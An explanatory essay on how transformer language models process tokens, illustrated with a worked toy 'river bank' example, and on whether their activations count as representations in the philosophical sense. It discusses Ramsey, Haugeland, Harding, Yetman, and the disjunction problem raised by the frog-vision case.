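# Tokens, Activations and Representation: When Does a Language Model's Internal Processing Count as Representing Something?

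## What happens to a token inside a language model?

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Inside the model, text exists only as numbers, first as whole numbers and then as long lists of decimals called vectors. Machine-learning researchers call these vectors "representations". Philosophers of mind use the word more strictly, for a state that stands for a thing and can be inaccurate, as a map can put a street in the wrong place. Much of cognitive science explains human and animal behavior by supposing that brains contain such states.

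People disagree about whether a language model also contains representations. Those who think it does point out that its vectors carry information about words, grammar and perhaps the world the words describe, and that the model's output depends on that information. Their opponents reply that the machine stores numbers and turns them into other numbers, and that any meaning comes from the people who write and read the text. Both sides mostly agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how to describe it, and their descriptions are hard to judge without having seen the arithmetic.

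### From text to a prediction

Take the sentence "The river bank flooded" and stop it after the third word, so that the model has "The river bank" to continue.

A small separate program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Tokens nearly coincide with words in English, but often don't in other languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. This number only identifies the token. Svozil (2025) notes in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20.

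The model replaces each token's number with an embedding, a vector it looks up in a table with one row per token. Training shapes these vectors so that, unlike the numbers, they can be usefully compared and combined. The model also needs information about word order, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same tokens.

Now the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design known as the transformer, which comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and each of its layers does two things. The first is attention, the step in which information moves from one position in the text to another. For every position the layer multiplies the current vector by three trained matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It then computes

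$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all the positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For the position of "bank", this means taking the dot product of its query with each key (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results), which gives one score per token. The layer divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, because very large scores would leave the training procedure with almost no slope to follow. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The result is a blend of the values, mixed in those shares.

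A layer runs several such operations in parallel, and each can track a different relation between tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of linking "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". In models that generate text, attention at a given position reaches only that position and earlier ones, so later words cannot alter the vector at an earlier word.

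The layer's other step, the feed-forward step, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a trained matrix, applies a simple rule such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another trained matrix. The model adds the output of each step to the vector already there. The vector at a position after any layer is an activation.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the final activation with that token's vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks a token, say "all", appends it to the text and runs the computation again, and this time "the" has a probability of 0.77. A chatbot produces its answer by repeating this process many times.

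### "Bank" in three numbers

Real embeddings are long (768 numbers in the 2019 model GPT-2 Small), but three numbers are enough to show how a model can distinguish two meanings of the same word. Suppose the first number rises with a word's association with water and the second with its association with money, while the third has no label. Let the embeddings be (1, 1, 0) for "bank", (2, 0, 1) for "river" and (0, 2, 1) for "savings". To keep the arithmetic short, the toy model has one layer, ignores "The" and word order, and uses each vector as its own query, key and value.

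In "The river bank", the score of "bank" with "river" is 1×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 2, and its score with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2. Dividing both by √3 leaves them equal, so the softmax gives each a share of one half. The blend is half of (2, 0, 1) plus half of (1, 1, 0), which is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), and adding it to the embedding gives (2.5, 1.5, 0.5). In this example, the feed-forward step subtracts 2 from each number and sets anything negative to zero. That yields (0.5, 0, 0), and adding it to (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) gives (3, 1.5, 0.5).

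The toy vocabulary has three candidates for the next token: "flooded" with the output vector (1, 0, 0), "lent" with (0, 1, 0) and "was" with (0.5, 0.5, 1). Their dot products with the final activation give scores of 3, 1.5 and 2.75, which the softmax converts into probabilities.

| Step | "The river bank" | "The savings bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "bank" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Attention adds | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) |
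| Activation after attention | (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 2.5, 0.5) |
| Feed-forward step adds | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| Final activation | (3, 1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 3, 0.5) |
| Probability of "flooded" | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Probability of "lent" | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "was" | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Both columns start from the same vector and apply the same rules. Only the neighbouring word differs, and by the end the model assigns higher probability to different continuations.

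The starting vector (1, 1, 0) is deliberately halfway between the two senses. Svozil cites a model by Arora and collaborators in which the single vector that older systems gave a word is roughly an average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "bank" meant a riverside, (2, 0, 0), half the time and a financial firm, (0, 2, 0), the other half, the average would be (1, 1, 0). A transformer also starts with one vector per token, but it then computes a new one for each occurrence.

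*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured this divergence in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The study used pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At each layer, it computed the cosine distance between the two activations at the shared word (0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles). In GPT-2 Small, the distance averaged 0.069 in the early layers, 0.215 in the middle layers and 0.167 in the late layers. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of the other two models.

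Changing the preceding words shifts an activation somewhat, even when the word's sense stays the same. So the team also tested words that keep their sense when the sentence is reordered ("The cat chased the mouse", "The mouse chased the cat") and found a median distance of 0.223 in Llama's middle layers, against 0.546 for the ambiguous words. This comparison helps, but it doesn't settle how much of the distance is due to meaning. One of their printed pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both, the decisive clue comes after "bank", where attention can't reach it. The difference between the two activations at "bank" therefore comes from the preceding words, "The" and "I need to go to the", which do little to distinguish the two senses.

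Scott and colleagues also moved activations from one sentence into the other. When they did this in GPT-2's middle layers, nearly four-fifths of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the activations came from. In the late layers, almost all of them did. The middle-layer result is more informative, because the output step uses only the final activation at each position, which makes a match in the late layers close to guaranteed.

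### Four things that "token-level processing" can mean

Someone who says a language model "only processes tokens" could be talking about any of four things, and the claim is more plausible for some of them than for others.

| | What it is | "bank" in the two phrases | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | An entry in the vocabulary list | Same | Nothing, once the vocabulary is set |
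| Embedding | The learned vector stored under that number | Same | Training |
| Activation | The vector computed at one position and layer | Different | Every new context |
| Weights | All the trained numbers that determine the computation | Same | Training |

The rows overlap a little, because the embedding table is part of the weights. The word "weights" can also mislead, because machine-learning papers call the shares that attention computes "attention weights", although these vary with the input and training does not fix them. Language models have many weights of the kind listed in the table. Jurafsky and Martin note that Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters (weights plus a smaller set of numbers called biases).

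Everyone agrees that token numbers are arbitrary labels. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, classes some tokenisation methods as "purely nominal" representation, meaning that relations among the labels don't correspond to any relations among the things labelled. He also distinguishes what a network might store in its weights from what its activation vectors might carry. A model's weights stay the same whatever text it processes, so anything they store is long-term, while activations are specific to one run on one text.

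Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in a huge body of text. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting model as good at completing text but not reliable at following instructions. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using sample prompts with good responses and usually also responses that people have ranked. The two stages select for different things, which matters because, on some theories, what a state represents depends on what a learning process selected it to do. The weights do not change during ordinary use, so within a conversation only the text and the activations change.

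### Vehicle, content and "feature"

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the streets are the content. In the toy example, (3, 1.5, 0.5) is a candidate vehicle. Its content, if it has one, is much less obvious. It might be a riverside, the fact that "river" came just before "bank", or the fact that "flooded" is a likely next token.

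Machine-learning researchers often use one word, "feature", for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher who works mainly on biological minds, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which belong to dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly meant properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes meant neurons or directions in the space of activations. The ambiguity is harmful when someone reports having "found a feature for" something, because locating a vehicle does not establish its content, and the two tasks may call for different methods.

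Much work on language models relies on the idea of a direction. In the toy example, water corresponds to the direction (1, 0, 0), and the dot product of an activation with that vector gives the activation's extent along it, which is 3 for the river sentence and 1.5 for the savings sentence. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, but Svozil explains that if small overlaps are allowed, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the number of components in the vectors. These overlaps cause interference. If an activation is $a\mathbf{u}+b\mathbf{v}$, with $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, then using a dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ to read off $a$ gives $a+b(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v})$, where the second term is noise from the other direction. A model therefore has room for far more distinctions than its vectors have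 components, but it cannot read them all at once without interference.

### Why engineers say "representation", and Ramsey's complaint

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe three usages of the word "representation", and the engineers' usage is the most permissive. By that usage, any non-constant function of some data is a representation of that data. Every activation in a transformer qualifies, because each is a function of the input text.

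This way of talking is useful to engineers, who want to know which intermediate vectors make a task easier and why. For instance, they can ask whether a vector keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the task and discards the rest. They can answer that mathematically, even if the philosophical question of what "really" represents something stays open.

The permissive sense of representation has some odd consequences. Baker and colleagues point out that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and causes represent their effects as readily as effects represent their causes. The permissive sense also allows one state to represent several things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture. Nor does this sense provide a way to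 say that a state has got something wrong. Deciding what a stricter notion should add is a task for the theory of representation.

In *Must cognition be representational?*, William Ramsey (2015, in print 2017) argued that using "representation" loosely empties the word of meaning. He was writing about cognitive science, two years before the first transformer. He objected to defining cognition as whatever involves representations, partly because the definition gives theorists a motive to find representations everywhere, since a model without them would not count as a model of cognition. His main example was connectionism, which explains the mind with networks of simple linked units. The units and links pass activation along and are essential to the processing, but Ramsey thought that in many connectionist models this role does not amount to representing anything. If every intermediate cause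 counts as a representation, he wrote, the representational theory of mind becomes the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he called "utterly vacuous".

Ramsey thought that people who believe brains or machines have representations should be the most alarmed, because a hypothesis that is true by definition cannot explain anything. He was not claiming that such representations don't exist.

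Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, applies the complaint to machine learning, where researchers often define what a network does as "representation learning" and so make it trivially true that networks represent. The complaint seems right about the effect of this usage but less so about the motive. An engineer who calls a hidden vector a representation usually needs a name for it, and is rarely trying to make the model a subject for cognitive science. But a reader who takes the word in the philosophers' sense may conclude, without any argument, that the network has representations in that sense. Yetman does think that language models have representations in a more substantial sense, but he argues for this from further conditions rather than from the terminology.

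### Two charges in "it is only data"

People who reject talk of representation in language models often say that the whole thing is only data. They may be making either of two objections.

One argument is that the symbols mean nothing to the machine. In the toy example, the labels "water" and "money" were there for the reader's benefit, and every number in the table would be the same without them. The philosopher John Searle made the point with his Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating the characters. If Searle is right, more elaborate rules would not make the symbols mean anything to the machine.

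The other objection is that the model computes little and mostly retrieves memorised text. Millière and Buckner connect this objection to the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that converses by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Because the objection is about mechanism, experiments can provide evidence for or against it, but correct answers alone can't settle it. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model can learn from prediction include the sentences "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model could complete both from memory, or it could calculate the first, and the output would look the same.

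Neither objection implies the other. A pocket calculator computes 317 × 46 without having stored the answer, and hardly anyone thinks the digits mean something to it. Someone who recites a friend's telephone number retrieves it whole and knows what it is. Yetman treats memorisation and table look-up as the rival to representation-based processing, and argues that the look-up explanation fails in some cases. He leaves open whether the representations he defends concern the world or only text. If his argument succeeds, it refutes the claim that models merely retrieve, but a follower of Searle could accept this and still deny that the model's states mean anything to it.

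## How does a representation differ from stored data?

A state can be both stored data and a representation, though people who call a model's vectors "only data" usually mean to deny that they are representations. A state is stored if it persists as a physical pattern that a system can retrieve later. It is a representation if it has content and that content matters to what the state does. A street map in a drawer is both, while a file of random digits is stored data that represents nothing. A lookout's shout of "Ship!" represents a ship but isn't stored, because the sound is gone a second later. Ripples on a pond are neither, since they soon vanish and aren't about anything.

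The examples in the table below are harder. The table's last column is about the system that contains the state, because people can treat almost anything as a sign. For example, a botanist can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree does this.

| State | Can the system keep and retrieve it? | What it carries information about | Does it represent anything for the system that contains it? |
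|---|---|---|---|
| Tree rings | They persist, but the tree never retrieves them | The tree's age and past growing seasons | No |
| Photograph on a disk | Yes | The light that reached the camera | No, though it represents a scene to people who view it |
| Thermostat's metal strip | No, it bends with the present temperature | Room temperature | Disputed |
| Firing of a rat's place cell | The firing is brief, but the connections between cells persist | The rat's location | Yes, on most accounts |
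| Token number | Yes, in the vocabulary list | Which piece of text occurred | It labels a piece of text, by the designers' convention |
| Activation | Only while the model is processing the text | The text so far | Disputed |

A thermostat's strip consists of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the room warms or cools and switches the furnace on or off. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the strip represents the temperature because its bending indicates the temperature and the manufacturer made it part of the switch for that reason. Others think the strip is only a link in a causal chain. A place cell is a neuron that fires when a rat is in a particular spot. Rats appear to use the pattern of connections among these cells as a map, even to plan a route before they set out, so philosophers often use place cells as an example of a representation in a brain.

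The phrase "stored data" fits a model's lasting weights better than its short-lived activations. Someone who applies it to activations is probably claiming that they have no content, rather than describing how they are stored, and that claim needs its own argument.

Some researchers make storage part of representation. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), an opinion paper from the Institute for Neural Computation in Bochum, proposes that mental representations are memory patterns that can turn out to be false. For example, the sight of a piece of rope may activate a person's stored pattern for a snake. The pattern can become active without a snake to cause it, and the paper treats this "causal decoupling" as the key to representation. Storage alone is not enough on this proposal, because a memory pattern that could never be false would not qualify.

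### Recording a description

The philosopher John Haugeland drew a related distinction, between recording and representing, in his essay "Representational Genera", first published around 1990. Martin Roth summarises the argument in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. Suppose someone photographs a page that describes a dog. Haugeland argued that the photograph records the description without translating it into a picture. Anyone who can read may recover the words from the photograph, but its own content is a pattern of light and dark from a certain angle, whereas the description's content is a dog.

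Haugeland went further and argued that pictures and sentences never have quite the same content. The sentence "The Earth is round" could be true of a transparent Earth, but a dark silhouette against a bright background would misrepresent one. Turning a picture into a description takes what he called wits, meaning background familiarity with the world, because the description contains things that the picture leaves out. One reader of Roth's post objected that if "content" means the thing referred to, a picture and a sentence may well share it. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect the first point, that a photograph of a page about a dog doesn't refer to a dog in either sense of "content".

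Token numbers count as recordings under Haugeland's distinction. A tokeniser can turn "The river bank flooded" into numbers and back without any information about rivers, just as a camera can copy a page in any language. The numbers preserve the sentence, but it doesn't follow that they represent a flood. The distinction is less helpful for activations. An activation combines information from several tokens and affects the model's prediction, so it does more than preserve the words. Whether that makes it a representation depends on what representation requires.

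### How much information does a state carry?

Most philosophical accounts start with correlation. A state carries information about something if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about that thing, and Yetman measures this with a quantity from the mathematical theory of communication, mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, the average surprise on finding out its value. If $X$ takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, then $H(X) = -\sum p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measured in bits. $H(X|Y)$ is the average surprise on finding out $X$ for someone who already knows $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, knowing $Y$ doesn't change the average surprise, so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

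Suppose $X$ is a yes/no feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the answer is "yes" half the time. Then $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Let $Y$ be an internal state that matches the feature 90% of the time, and is equally reliable for both answers. For someone who knows $Y$, one answer has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which gives

$$H(X|Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

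The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information (1 − 0.469). It is right nine times out of ten but removes only about half of the uncertainty.

If the state matches the feature only 10% of the time, it again carries 0.53 bits, because an observer could reverse every reading. A state that never matches the feature carries the full bit. Mutual information measures how closely two things depend on each other, but not whether one is mistaken about the other. It is also symmetrical, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. Representation can hold in only one direction, as when a map represents a city but the city does not represent the map.

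The larger problem, which Yetman accepts, is that almost everything correlates with everything else in some way. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A state that matches our yes/no feature 51% of the time still carries about 0.0003 bits about it, and Yetman's information condition requires only that the amount be above zero. He expects the states that real systems exploit to carry much more, since a system with limited resources is unlikely to use a nearly useless proxy.

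Even a strong correlation doesn't determine which thing a state represents. In an example from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the brain activity that a dog produces in a viewer carries information about the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. Choosing the thing about which the state carries the most information doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an animal meets equal numbers of snakes and pieces of rope, and one of its internal states switches on for anything that looks like a snake. Nine-tenths of the snakes and one-tenth of the ropes look like snakes. The state then carries 0.53 bits about whether a snake is present and a full bit about whether something looks like one. If a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, this one would represent looking like a snake, and the animal would make no mistake when it fled from a rope that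 looked like one.

Without a further condition, "represents" would be an empty term, as Ramsey feared. Tonneau, reviewing Ramsey's work, repeats Searle's example of the stomach. Mathematics can describe the stages of digestion, so a theorist with loose enough criteria could claim that the stomach computes or represents mathematical functions. Dretske based his 1981 account of content on the mathematics of information, but he also appealed to function to narrow it down, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains.

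### Ramsey's job-description challenge

Ramsey's complaint that the word "representation" has become vacuous goes back to his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. There he turned it into the job-description challenge, which requires anyone who says that a system contains representations to explain what those states do that makes them representations. Ward (2026) points out that Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of what gives a representation its particular content, which philosophers had discussed far more. An account of why a state is about dogs and not foxes assumes that the state is about something.

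Ramsey illustrates the demand with an imaginary theory of disease in *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter. A researcher claims that representations cause most illnesses, but uses "representations" to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory may explain a great deal, because viruses and bacteria do cause illness, but nothing in the explanation depends on their representing anything. Ramsey had previously asked only whether the states that theorists call representations explain anything. He came to think this was a mistake, because a state can explain a great deal even if none of the explanation depends on its being a representation.

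Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey replied that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input, and what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates the earlier meal. He suspected that every tidy definition of representation would face similar counterexamples, because the ordinary concept is a loose cluster of features with no single essence. He instead described in detail what a state does and then asked whether people would recognise that role as representing. He admitted that this is a judgement call. That is a real weakness when the state belongs to a language model, because people's judgements about language models are what is in dispute.

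Ramsey's best-known target is what he calls the receptor notion. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018) describes this as the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Ramsey thinks scientists rely on this notion when they attribute representations to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, to cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and even to the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap. By the same rule, smoke represents fire, rust represents damp, and the firing pin of a gun represents the squeeze of the trigger. Ramsey takes these results to show that reliable detection isn't representation. According to Sprevak, Ramsey holds that what scientists call representations in such cases can be redescribed as causal relays with little effect on scientific practice. The thermostat's strip looks like one of these relays. An engineer can explain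 it completely by describing how warmth bends the strip and how the bend works the switch, without saying that the strip is about temperature.

Akagi tries to rescue the receptor notion by adding the background condition that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms, which explains why nobody ascribes them to guns. This is a plausible description of how scientists talk. Oddly, though, whether a language model has representations would then depend on whether people came to regard it as something like an organism, and no discovery about its activations could settle that by itself.

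Ramsey concluded that representations help explain thinking in classical theories, which treat it as the manipulation of symbols, but mostly do not in newer ones such as connectionism. Language models are neural networks, the kind of system connectionists studied, so this conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who find representations in them. They need to show both that some part of a model reliably responds to, say, plural nouns and that the response does something a firing pin does not do.

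### Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from explanations that researchers already give of how models behave. BERT, a language model from 2018, can be trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. If it wrongly rejected "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher might suggest that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding argues that this explanation can be true or false only if there is such a thing as a model representing a word as a verb.

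Her criteria apply to a system performing a task. Call the set of inputs $D$, and let $h(s)$ be the activation at some chosen layer and position when the system processes input $s$. Then $h(D)$ is the whole collection of these activations, one for each input. The collection represents a property $Z$, such as part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** $h(D)$ carries information about $Z$.
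- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** for a given input $s$, it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$.

The change from $h(D)$ to $h(s)$ matters because mutual information depends on how often things occur together across many cases, whereas a mistake happens on a particular occasion. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that defenders of different theories can adapt, and she declines to call them necessary and sufficient. In a later version of the paper, she adds that researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

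Yetman's list has four conditions, and he illustrates them with a map of Toronto.

| Condition | What it requires of a system S, its state R and a feature z | The map of Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Information | R carries information about z | The lines on the map correlate with the streets |
| Exploitability | S can exploit that information | A driver can steer by the map, and not merely mop up spilled milk with it |
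| Behaviour | Exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour | The driver finds the way from many starting points |
| Role | R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour | The driver's turns depend causally on the map |

Under the exploitability condition, a system exploits information when its behaviour depends on the vehicle in a way that suits the vehicle's supposed content. The condition refers to the vehicle because, as Yetman notes, information isn't a substance and only the vehicle has effects. Behaviour is "robust" if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers all of these conditions, while a purely physical account would need a different explanation for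 each.

Under the role condition, the map doesn't represent the ink at the factory, because the driver does nothing related to that ink, even though the map carries information about it. Yetman claims only that his four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation, so a state that fails some of them might still be a representation.

Harding's criteria tie a representation to a particular task, which Yetman thinks is too narrow. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to drive from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and the same map explains how they manage any other trip in the city. He is right that a representation should explain performance on more than one task. But evidence comes from particular tasks, so researchers need to test several before making the broader claim.

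Yetman's conditions may not meet Ramsey's challenge. They improve on information alone by excluding correlations that the system doesn't use, but the thermostat's strip still seems to satisfy them. It carries information about the room's temperature, the switch uses that information, the thermostat keeps the room warm in all sorts of weather, and the strip is part of the mechanism. Yetman may accept this result, since he allows any organised physical entity to count as a system. Ramsey would object that the conditions count a relay as a representation.

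### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Harding's third criterion, the one Yetman rejects, might seem to supply what is missing. Harding included it because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. If they explain its behaviour in terms of representations, she wrote in 2023, "it is precisely misrepresentation which explains its failure" on a given input.

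*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criterion to a network that compares pairs of things. Suppose the things are faces, and one of the network's internal states almost always tracks whether two faces show the same expression. On one occasion the expressions differ, but the state takes its usual value for a match, and the network answers wrongly. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the expressions as the same, and perhaps that this helps explain the wrong answer.

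Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost every time, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by keeping to them. Success depends on how the system uses the representation and what the system is trying to do, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Yetman concludes that criteria for representation need not mention misrepresentation. He adds in a note that nobody can know something untrue, but it would be strange to deny for that reason that knowledge is a representational state.

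The driving examples refute Harding's 2023 sentence, because the driver with the upside-down map fails even though the map misrepresents nothing. But Harding dropped the claim in her later version, where she calls misrepresentation "one source of failure". She says there that a representation is incorrect if, when used in the normal way, it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. She says this will typically make the system perform worse, and the highway map is one of the exceptions she allows for.

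Yetman's examples also rely on misrepresentation, the idea he wants to leave out. The map of the highways is a good example only because it misrepresents the other streets. He has shown that an error need not cause a failure. That is compatible with the claim that every representation could be in error, and Harding's criterion requires only that possibility.

His point about knowledge doesn't establish much either. A belief can't be false while it counts as knowledge, but the person could have held the same belief when it was false, just as a winning lottery ticket could have lost if other numbers had come up. Knowledge would be a counterexample only if the underlying state could not have been wrong.

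Millière and Buckner defend the requirement on different grounds, arguing that the capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a "mere causal mediator", a state that passes an effect along and can't be right or wrong about anything. A candle under the thermostat's strip in a cold room will make the furnace switch off. If the strip represents the room's temperature, it has misrepresented it, but if the strip is only a relay, there is no mistake. The information and use conditions don't determine which description is correct, because the strip bends in the same way and has the same effect on the switch under both. Ramsey reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary usage. He writes that if someone announced a technical notion of representation that didn't allow for misrepresentation, people would conclude that the state wasn't playing a representational role.

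Some interpretability researchers have adopted the requirement outright. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states, "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." Millière and Buckner, however, argue that an experimenter can't look for a capacity for error the way one looks for a correlation, because whether a state is in error depends on what it is supposed to be about. They think a theory of content must first supply a standard of correctness, usually by appeal to the state's function. An experimenter can check whether the model's mistakes coincide with the state taking the wrong value only after that standard is in place. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, they treat Harding's third criterion as a condition that any adequate theory of content should satisfy, and they use it as a diagnostic once they have such a theory.

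This position is stronger because it preserves the difference between being wrong and merely having an unusual cause, which Yetman's four conditions do not guarantee. The internal state of the animal that flees from ropes carries information about snakes and about things that look like snakes, and the animal's flight depends robustly on both, so by Yetman's conditions the state could represent either. Fleeing from a rope is a mistake if the state represents snakes, but not if it represents things that look like snakes. Yetman could reply that the state represents both, but then a single flight would be both a mistake and not a mistake, and calling the state a representation would not help explain the flight.

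Anyone who accepts the requirement needs a theory of content before they can say that a model represents something, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Researchers can apply Yetman's conditions without settling that disagreement. The conditions may well be enough to rule out mere look-up, since a list of stored answers can't support robust behaviour in new cases.

Carrying information and affecting the model's output are not enough to settle what the toy model's activation for "The river bank" represents. Suppose the phrase opens a news report about a lender called River Bank, with the name typed without capitals. The model computes the same vector as before, (3, 1.5, 0.5), and again gives "flooded" a much higher probability than "lent". The vector is wrong if it represents a riverside, but correct if it represents the fact that "river" came just before "bank", in which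 case the poor prediction has some other explanation. The vector carries information about both, and the model's output depends on it in the same way under either description.

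## What decides what a representation is about?

Philosophers have spent decades on a simpler case of the problem raised by the vector for "The river bank". The case comes from a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues on frog vision. Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, which makes the frog shoot out its tongue. In a pond the moving thing is usually a fly, but it may be a bee, and in a laboratory it may be a metal pellet.

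Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the firing represents.

| If the firing represents | Response to a fly | Response to an edible bee | Response to a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| frog food | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| a small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

A theory of content has to supply a reason for choosing one of these rows, or explain why no choice is needed.

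### Content as correlation

The obvious suggestion that a state represents its cause leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) starts from a crude version, on which a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every R has an F as its cause. Flies don't cause every firing of the frog's cells, so by this rule the cells don't represent flies. They represent "a fly or a bee or a pellet", because one of these causes every firing, and the frog is never wrong about that. This is called the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed it in the 1980s. Suppose a small fox makes Joan think that a cat is present. On the crude theory her thought means "a cat or a small fox is present", so it is true. Anything else that caused the thought would widen its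 meaning in the same way.

Probabilities don't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose that of every 100 times the frog's cells fire, flies cause 80, bees 15 and pellets 5. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 0.8, of a fly or a bee 0.95, and of a fly, a bee or a pellet 1. A theory that picks the most probable cause will therefore pick the longest list. A theory could instead pick whatever makes a firing most probable. If a passing fly triggers the cells 90% of the time and a passing bee 50%, the probability for "a fly or a bee" lies somewhere in between, so this theory picks flies over the longer list. But the cells respond to a fly only through the pattern of light on the retina, and that pattern triggers them more reliably than flies do, since some flies pass unseen. The theory therefore implies that the frog represents a pattern in its own eye. Philosophers call this the distality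 problem, because the content ends up too close to the animal. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat solving both problems together as a separate challenge, which they call "the hard problem".

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in its article on causal theories, was asymmetric dependency. A wrong cause produces the state only because the right cause does, and the reverse doesn't hold. Foxes make Joan think of cats because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, foxes would too, but if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still make her think of cats. The idea works well for Joan, but the frog can't learn to tell flies from pellets. Any change that made its cells ignore one would make them ignore the other, so the dependence runs equally in both directions. Both links depend on the cells' response to small, dark, moving things,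 which suggests that the frog represents those and is right about the pellet.

### Content as function

A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Teleosemantics uses such functions to explain error. A state can fail to do what states of its type were selected to do, and a representation that fails in the relevant way is mistaken. This standard is purely descriptive and does not assume that evolution has goals.

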